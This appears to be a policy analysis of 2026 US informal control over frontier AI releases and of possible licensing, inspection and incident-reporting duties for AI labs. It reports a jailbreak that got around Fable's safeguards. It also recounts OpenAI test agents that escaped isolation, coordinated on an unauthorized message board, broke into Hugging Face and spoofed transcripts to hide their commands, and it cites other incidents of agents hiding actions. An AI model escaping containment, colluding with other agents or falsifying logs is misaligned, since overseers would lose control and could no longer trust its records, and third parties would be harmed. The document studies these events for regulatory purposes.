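In June 2026, the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to delay the wide release of one of its own models. No statute required either company to get permission, and President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement ten days before the first action. Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that officials control releases through powers Congress granted for other purposes, or through requests that those powers make hard to refuse.

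### From voluntary tests to Executive Order 14409

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examine their models before release. In May 2026, many of the other leading labs agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute wanted to keep the testing voluntary and warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

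Officials had become more worried about hacking since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A draft executive order from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days' access to such models, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The order that Trump signed on June 2 settled on 30. Section 3 of the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a process within 60 days:

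1. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.
3. Developers and officials choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

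The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so a developer that follows the whole process could wait much longer than a month to launch publicly.

The order's promise not to require licenses is also narrow. It states only that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which included Commerce's power over exports. Using that power against a model therefore didn't breach the order, though it was hard to reconcile with the order's stated opposition to burdensome regulation.

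### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The US and British governments reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world, and made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

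The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and use the model as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused.

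Anthropic thought the danger was trivial. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and that every other model Anthropic later tested could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

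If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but Commerce has offered no public evidence against its account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation, S&P Global (2026) reported. He named CAISI as the office that does such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are hard to reconcile without seeing the evaluation.

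Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. A licensing agency might have imposed much the same conditions. Some of the promises extended work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, but it made them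 all after two and a half weeks of negotiation, while its best products were off the market.

### A request to OpenAI

When OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to give the model only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

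OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. It called this a short-term step and said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. On July 7, the administration approved a broad launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the public got the model two days later.

Officials didn't issue an order this time, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its two newest models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later frontier model. We can't know how much the threat influenced OpenAI, but Kessler came close to making it explicit. When a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next lab come forward,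 Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's process.

### The framework that nobody published

The agencies finished their framework by the August 1 deadline. The White House refused to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two aren't independent opinions.) However, the framework does leave out open models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026).

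Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and later sued. In September the government released 132 pages, which told the public very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused it on October 30, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

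The government withheld all 30 records it found (60 pages). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the official index, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. Officials cited exemptions for classified information, material that another statute protects, and internal deliberations. The exemption for internal deliberations is an odd one to apply to a document that the White House had described as finished.

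A week later, a new concern arose about who controls the testers. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at Commerce's testing center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been told to report informally to a White House office. If politicians can pressure the people who measure a model's dangers, it matters less who has the formal power to block its release. Congress had not replaced any of these arrangements by the start of December.

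### The administration's case

The administration's best argument for sending Anthropic a private letter is speed. A letter takes effect at once, without a public rulemaking. Kessler told Congress that it also doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications. If a jailbreak really had turned a widely available model into a weapon, a process lasting months would have been too slow to help. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent similar letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

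The restrictions were also brief. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13. A formal licensing system could easily have taken longer. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick said he was withdrawing the controls because of BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". That at least fits the claim that officials wanted the problem fixed. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and another administration might have done something similar.

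Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases, but he told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". This is a reasonable defense of one emergency order, but it doesn't explain why companies and the public still couldn't read the rules three months after officials finished writing them.

### How this differs from a license

A well-drafted licensing statute would differ from the practice of 2026 on five points, but Congress could write vague standards or leave out deadlines, and the statute could then fail on most of those points too.

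| Point | Practice in 2026 | Well-drafted statutory license |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control law for Anthropic; a request for OpenAI | An act of Congress about AI models |
| Criteria | Secret | Public, even if some tests are classified |
| Deadline | None for a decision | A fixed period, with a stated result if the agency misses it |
| Appeal | Very limited against an export order; none against a request | Written reasons, a hearing and court review |
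| Equal treatment | Negotiated company by company | The same test for every developer above a threshold |

The legal basis for the letter to Anthropic was shaky. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a license where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person in the world.

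It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

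Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's likely reply, that a foreign lab could train its own model on Fable's answers, so selling access gradually gives away the technology. But under the export rules for ordinary software, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code can count as an export, while giving them the version that a computer runs does not, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from that version to the source code.

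Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. Commerce would have had a much stronger case for controlling the weights, but that would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in court on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the challenge.

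Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because labs could otherwise train their models to pass. But officials could still publish the threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could add the technical features that concern it to an existing category of the export-control list. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger, public or classified, should only select models for closer study of their abilities and the company's release plans.

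Some members of Congress noticed the lack of criteria early. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted, who would decide and by when, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

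The letter to Anthropic applied "until further notice". A proposal in War on the Rocks would require the government to justify each restriction in writing, with independently validated findings, and the restriction would lapse if officials missed a deadline. A company in Anthropic's position currently has few ways to force a decision. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review. A challenger has to show, for example, that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it had agreed to a request.

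The evidence on whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI equally is mixed. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the company was fighting that label in court when the letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But OpenAI also had to hold back a model, and Amazon, whose report apparently started the affair, is a major investor in Anthropic. A vendetta is possible but unproven. Anthropic was certainly hurt more, since it lost products that customers were already using while OpenAI launched about two weeks late. Without public criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the difference was justified.

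Officials can also use their choice of trusted partners to hand out favors. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other, or the president delaying one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which his family has invested. It gives no evidence that either has happened, but a secret framework would make such favors hard to discover.

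### Duties without permission

Other governments regulate the same companies without deciding when they may launch. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but developers don't need its approval to release one. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the Commission relied on these existing duties and supported a staged release, according to the newsletter techieray.

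California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers. None of these laws requires permission to release a model, so none would have delayed GPT-5.6 until an official approved it. But a company and its competitors can all read the requirements in advance.

### Why control was so easy, and what it missed

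The government restricted the newest models from two of the world's leading labs with one letter and one request. Both labs are American and run their best models on servers they control, so they can cut off access within hours. Supervising fifty labs in a dozen countries this way would have been far harder, which makes a concentrated market an advantage for anyone worried mainly about danger.

The advantage disappears when a developer publishes its model's weights, because export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable and could exploit the one in Amazon's report. The letter had no effect on Kimi, so attackers could have had those particular abilities throughout June. Meanwhile, the organizations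 using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access to it for two weeks.

Informal control is also easy to abuse. A lab that will soon need approval for its next model has good reason not to complain about the last decision or about demands unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly dictate what a model may say about politics, since Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, calls the system an involuntary licensing regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

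The government could just as easily block too little as block too much, though most of these critics worry only about the second risk. No law requires officials to test a new frontier model or to stop a dangerous one, and a lab on good terms with the White House might release a model with little scrutiny.

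## Which safety duties could each regime impose?

A statute could replace this discretion with duties that every lab knows in advance. Vipra and Korinek listed such duties in 2023. They argued that a company facing weak competition can let quality slip without losing customers, so a regulator has to set the standard. They count safety, privacy, nondiscrimination, reliability and interoperability as parts of quality.

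One proposal combines two policies. Antitrust authorities would watch for predatory pricing and for mergers with suppliers or customers, to keep the market contestable, meaning that a newcomer could realistically challenge the leaders. Regulators would hold the makers of the most capable models to utility-like standards. They might also license the whole business, with conditions on safety, prices and service, and revoke the license if a model caused certain harms.

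This reasoning works well for the kinds of quality that customers notice, such as outages or leaks of their own data, but badly for harm to other people. A customer who wants help with a biological weapon won't leave for a safer supplier, and most other customers won't pay extra to stop a stranger from getting that help. More competition could make this kind of safety worse, and Vipra and Korinek themselves warn that rivalry may push labs to skimp on safety research. They don't think a concentrated market is reliably safer, though. A few companies are easier to monitor, but monopoly profits can pay for faster progress toward dangerous models, and rich companies can more easily capture their regulator. Rules against catastrophic harm are therefore needed however many labs there are.

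A single license covering safety, prices and service would also be awkward to enforce. If a lab overcharged its customers, revoking the license would take a safe product away from them. If its model proved dangerous, a regulator also responsible for keeping the service running might hesitate to suspend it. Separate licenses, or at least separate penalties, would avoid both problems.

### Duties borrowed from other industries

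Most of the safety duties that people propose for AI labs already exist in some other industry.

| Duty | Where it comes from | How officials would enforce it | What they would measure | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety standards | Aircraft certification | Fines; refusing or suspending a license | Dangerous abilities; how often safeguards fail under attack | Danger |
| Safety costs recovered in prices | Electricity rate cases | Refusing to let customers pay for wasteful work | Spending on approved safety work | Market power |
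| Inspection | Bank supervision | A right of entry, backed by orders and fines | Whether the lab follows its own procedures | Mostly danger |
| Incident reporting | Aviation and nuclear power | Fines for late or missing reports | Number, type and severity of incidents | Danger |
| Continuity of service | Telephone and gas companies | Approval before a company withdraws a service | Outages, notice given, time needed to switch | Market power |
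| Customer screening | Banks' know-your-customer rules | Fines; loss of a license | Dangerous customers admitted, honest ones refused | Danger |
| Research levy | A former surcharge on US natural gas shipments | Collection like a tax | Revenue or computing power | Danger |

A utility commission can also impose safety standards, as the rules on sagging power lines and ruptured pipes show. But it usually focuses on whether customers get good service, and a model that explains how to make a virus to a customer who wants to know would meet that standard. A licensing agency would judge the model by the harm it could do to other people.

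### Standards and inspection

ARI's blueprint has the most detailed version of minimum standards. Each large developer would have to cover five kinds of risk in its safety framework:

- chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons
- hacking
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each risk, the developer would state how it tests for the danger, which results require a response, and when it will notify the government. Regulators could tighten the standards over time but could not lower the margin of safety. That limit would stop developers from loosening their own commitments whenever they like. But it assumes that officials can tell whether one margin is larger than another, which is hard for a risk like loss of control.

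Standards do little unless someone checks compliance. ARI wants a permanent team of examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. They would assess whether a lab follows its own framework and whether that framework meets the federal minimum. They would also test the models, because tests and inspections catch different failures. Examiners might learn from a test that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the lab had done nothing about it, or from an inspection that the lab had never run the test.

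California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets standards but provides for little inspection. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues (2026) view the law more favorably in *Trust but Verify*, describing it as a way of gathering evidence in which labs design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check the claims. But they also think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

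### Who pays for safety

Under rate-of-return regulation, customers pay for safety, because approved costs go into the price. The hypothetical lab described earlier sold 5 quadrillion tokens for $55 billion, or $11 per million. If the commission ordered it to spend another $2 billion a year on testing and monitoring, the price would rise by 40 cents per million tokens, less than 4 percent, and shareholders would lose nothing. Under a price cap, the $2 billion would come out of profits until the next review, so the regulator would need to add a separate allowance or expect the lab to skimp on testing and monitoring.

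Cost recovery works only if customers can't leave. In a competitive market, a lab that charged 40 cents more to pay for testing could lose business to one that skipped it. Unlike most of the other duties, this one therefore depends on market power, and the frontier labs may not have enough of it.

The formula also favors safety equipment over safety staff. A lab earns a return on equipment but not on salaries, so it would rather buy an isolated computer cluster for testing than hire people to run better tests. California dealt with a similar problem in 2019, when it required its large electric companies to make $5 billion of wildfire-safety investments on which shareholders would earn no return. A commission could likewise require a lab to buy safety equipment without earning a return on it.

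Deciding what counts as safety would be harder. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A generous commission could end up making customers pay for ordinary product development, and its accounts would show how much the lab had spent but not whether the spending had made anyone safer.

Vipra and Korinek borrow another idea from banking. Large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks, and frontier labs could similarly be required to invest in safety research in proportion to theirs. The comparison is loose, because a bank can use its capital to absorb losses, while a lab has already spent its research money, whether or not the research found anything.

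A levy would let someone other than the lab choose the research. Interstate gas pipelines in the United States once collected a federally approved surcharge that paid for a research institute serving the whole industry. A 1 percent levy on Anthropic's revenue would raise $680 million a year at its third-quarter annual rate of $68 billion. Revenue is easy to audit, and every lab could use the published findings. But a levy on sales would collect nothing from a lab that built a dangerous model and sold nothing, or from one that gave its weights away. A levy on the computing power used for training would collect from both.

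### Incident reports

Airlines and nuclear plants must report accidents and many smaller failures, because a series of small failures can warn of a large one. The most important choice in writing such a rule is how serious an event must be before a company must report it. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* explains that California set a high threshold, limiting the duty to cases of physical harm, whereas a law then planned in New York would have covered risks of serious harm before any harm occurred.

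A lower reporting threshold would produce many reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes an earlier study in which METR examined four companies and documented 44 incidents of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done. METR wants labs to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

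Raw incident counts can mislead. Suppose one lab reports 80 incidents in 100 million hours of agent activity and another reports 10 in 5 million hours. The first lab has eight times as many incidents but less than half the rate (0.8 per million hours, against 2). The second lab may also have reported fewer incidents because poor monitoring missed some. A regulator would need to know each lab's hours of activity and the quality of its monitoring before comparing them.

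Labs will also report less if every admission becomes evidence against them. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is true, OpenAI left about two-thirds of the incidents out of its voluntary disclosures. Other labs may respond to the lawsuit by keeping fewer records. ARI proposes never penalizing a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, while leaving it liable for the harm itself. That seems right, provided that regulators punish labs more severely for missing records than for keeping records that embarrass them.

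### Agreements between competitors

Some safety measures are expensive for a lab to take alone. Suppose two labs are about to release similar models, and each thinks another month of testing would save it $1 billion in costs from accidents and lawsuits. If only one waits, it loses $2 billion of business to the other. If both wait, each loses only $300 million in delayed sales. The table gives the first lab's gain or loss compared with both releasing immediately.

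| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | gains $0.7 billion | loses $1 billion |
| Lab releases | gains $2 billion | no change |

The lab does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release, although each would have been $700 million better off if both had waited. A binding agreement with a penalty of more than $1.3 billion for breaking it would change the result.

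After OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, state lawmakers Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Two weeks later, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

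The suit looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behavior alone doesn't establish an agreement. Labs that privately agreed to delay their models would be at greater risk. In 1978, the Court rejected a safety defense from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The labs could expect a similar ruling.

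A regulator could approve safety agreements between AI labs in advance. The Defense Production Act already allows this for national defense, and it gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they stay within an approved plan. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate their pandemic response. Labs could submit a written agreement on, say, testing before release or sharing newly discovered jailbreaks. The regulator would exclude any terms on prices or customers, send an official to the labs' meetings and set an expiry date.

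The regulator would also have to consider people outside the agreement. In the example, both labs gain from waiting, but their customers go a month without a better model. If officials already know that every lab should test for another month, they can require it without an agreement. Approved agreements are more useful when the labs understand a new danger before the regulator does.

### When a lab should refuse to serve

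Utilities must supply every customer who meets their published terms, and they often need permission to withdraw a service. Telephone companies, for example, generally need federal approval to discontinue one. Vipra and Korinek would require AI companies to minimize outages and notify customers of them, because some businesses can't easily switch to another model. Outages can also threaten safety if a hospital or a security team depends on the service.

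But a lab sometimes has a good reason not to serve. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organizations, which would use the model to secure their software. Results from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks, give the concern some support. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, according to results quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and every other combination of model and agent software succeeded on fewer than 15.

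Under a strict duty to serve, any company that could pay the published price could have demanded Mythos Preview. The same conflict appears in Vipra and Korinek's proposal, which counts a safety precaution as a failure of reliability. Their examples of companies pulling access "arbitrarily" include OpenAI's decision in 2019 to restrict an early version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it for misinformation.

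Utility law lets companies refuse service in some cases, but these exceptions are too narrow for AI. An electric company can refuse to connect a house with dangerous wiring, but it doesn't normally ask what the residents plan to do with the electricity. Similarly, a telephone company doesn't ask new customers whether they intend to commit fraud. An AI lab would have to refuse some people because of what they might do with the service. Banking and controlled-drug distribution are better precedents, because companies in those industries have to check their customers and can be penalized for serving the wrong ones.

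Even a good screening process would turn away many honest customers. Suppose 10,000 organizations apply for a restricted model and 100 of them are malicious. The lab correctly refuses 95 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the rest:

| Applicants | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious | 5 | 95 |
| 9,900 honest | 9,405 | 495 |

Of the 590 organizations refused, 84 percent are honest, and each of these would have a complaint under a duty to serve. Stricter screening would keep out some of the five attackers who still get through, but it would also refuse additional honest applicants. How strict the screening should be depends on how much damage one attacker could do. A regulator who sees only customers' complaints would probably make it too loose.

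A lab can also use safety as an excuse for favoritism. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek worried that OpenAI had given Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley an advantage over their competitors through early access to GPT-4. Restricting a hacking model to chosen companies gives them a similar advantage, because they can fix their software first. Willison argues that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software, and considers the July break-in the best evidence of this so far. Defenders outside the program may face attackers with better tools than their own.

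A duty to serve could still apply if the published terms included the vetting. The lab would list objective requirements, such as a verified identity, a defensive purpose and secure systems, and would have to accept everyone who met them. An outside body would decide whether the capability was dangerous enough to restrict and hear appeals from organizations the lab refused. This would leave the lab less room to favor its partners or hurt its rivals.

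The restriction should also expire unless the regulator renews it, because it mostly inconveniences honest customers once other available models catch up. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

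Anthropic's June releases suggest another way to divide the two regimes. A duty to serve could cover Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, and a license could control access to Mythos 5. The regulator would still have to settle disputes about the safeguards, because a filter that blocks too many harmless requests also makes the service worse.

### Risks that arise before any sale

A lab can also cause harm before it has any customers. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, points out that labs often use their most capable models internally for months before release. These models have broad permissions and work on the research that will produce their successors. No federal rule requires an independent assessment of the risks.

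Utility regulators have little reason to look at this stage, because they oversee prices and service. They do audit costs, so a commission could learn how much computing power a lab used for its own research, but the accounts wouldn't show what the models were doing with it.

ARI's blueprint covers internal use directly. Labs would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research, much like public companies' financial reports, and would have to report major changes within four business days. The reports would include the share of computing power that AI systems used for autonomous research and the share of the systems' work that people checked. Both figures can be audited, but the second could be high even if each reviewer approved a thousand results an hour. ARI therefore also wants labs to report whether reviewers have enough time and information to assess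 what they approve, and whether they can intervene.

### Testing the regimes on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including one it used only for internal research. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect what the models could do without them. The AI agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

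METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand complete transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact what they published. METR is therefore a good source on what the agents did that week, but not on how OpenAI managed the risk before and afterwards, which the investigation mostly did not cover.

**A price regulator** would probably have noticed nothing. OpenAI said that the incident didn't affect its customers' data or the availability of its products, so every measure of service quality would have looked normal. The commission would have seen the cost of the test months later, as part of a research budget. It could then have refused to let OpenAI charge customers for the cleanup, on the ground that a prudent company would have prevented the break-in. That would give a lab some reason to be careful, but only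 if its rates were regulated.

**A deployment license**, which a lab needs before releasing a model, would have helped only a little more. The internal research model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI had not offered it for release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The Trump administration had cleared its model family for public launch on July 7, the day before the agents set up the message board they used for the attack. Officials could have studied that model closely without learning how OpenAI ran its internal tests.

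Release testing might even have falsely reassured regulators. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe. If so, a regulator testing the commercial version would have found a safer system than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Release rules can also increase the danger, because labs have to run more tests of dangerous abilities to pass, some with safeguards switched off. A government that requires such tests should also regulate where labs run them.

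**A development license**, which a lab needs to train and run a powerful model even internally, would have given officials the best chance to intervene. It could have required an approved test environment, immediate reports of any escape and an inspector with access to the logs. There were warnings to act on. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that about six weeks before the attack, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

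An inspector, who would have known less about the system than OpenAI's own staff, might have made the same decision. A fixed rule, such as an automatic halt whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, would have been more useful. It would also stop some harmless tests, and labs would complain about the wasted computing time. But it wouldn't depend on a tired engineer or a visiting official correctly judging how serious an alert was.

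Even a strict reporting deadline would not have guaranteed a quick response. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehavior to realize that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A rule requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would not have applied during that week, so a license would also have to set monitoring standards.

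The thresholds in current laws and bills are too high to cover a break-in like this one. California officials said it didn't meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The FRONTIER Act's emergency power probably wouldn't have applied either, because it is reserved for imminent catastrophic risks. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the state's law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

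California is trying to get some of these duties from a court. Its November lawsuit argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and asks a judge to order changes (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the state wins, OpenAI could face something like the conditions of a development license, but no other lab would. OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. But that is a better argument for a rule covering all major labs than for leaving OpenAI alone.

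None of these regimes would automatically lead to a good investigation after an incident. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the break-in had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

METR's report contains a good argument for an investigative body with a legal right of entry. Its investigators knew that harsh findings might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

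### What nobody can measure yet

Every duty that addresses danger depends on someone being able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, which is still very difficult for containment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee their agents will stay inside test environments.

Suppose a lab runs 10,000 agents and none escapes. If the agents act independently, the lab can be 95 percent confident that the true escape rate is below about 3 in 10,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. Among 30,000 agents, a rate just under that limit would mean about nine escapes on average. A regulator who wanted the same confidence that the expected number was below one would need about 90,000 runs without an escape, and would have to repeat them whenever the lab made an important change to the model or its tools.

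Those figures are also too optimistic, because the agents at OpenAI didn't act independently. One set up a message board, hundreds of others found it, and together they did things that METR thinks none could have done alone. Testing agents one at a time would have missed this. Nobody has a reliable way to predict what a large group of agents will do from the behavior of a few.

Records of what agents did are becoming less trustworthy too. OpenAI's agents found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found successful, small-scale spoofing in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehavior and argued that labs should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. An inspector who relies on a lab's logs needs to know that the agents under inspection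 can't edit them.

There is also far too much material for people to read. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from a single week at one company, and it gave much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as "often-unreliable". A government inspectorate would have to do the same for every lab it supervised.

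## What happened to safety, entry and innovation in industries regulated this way?

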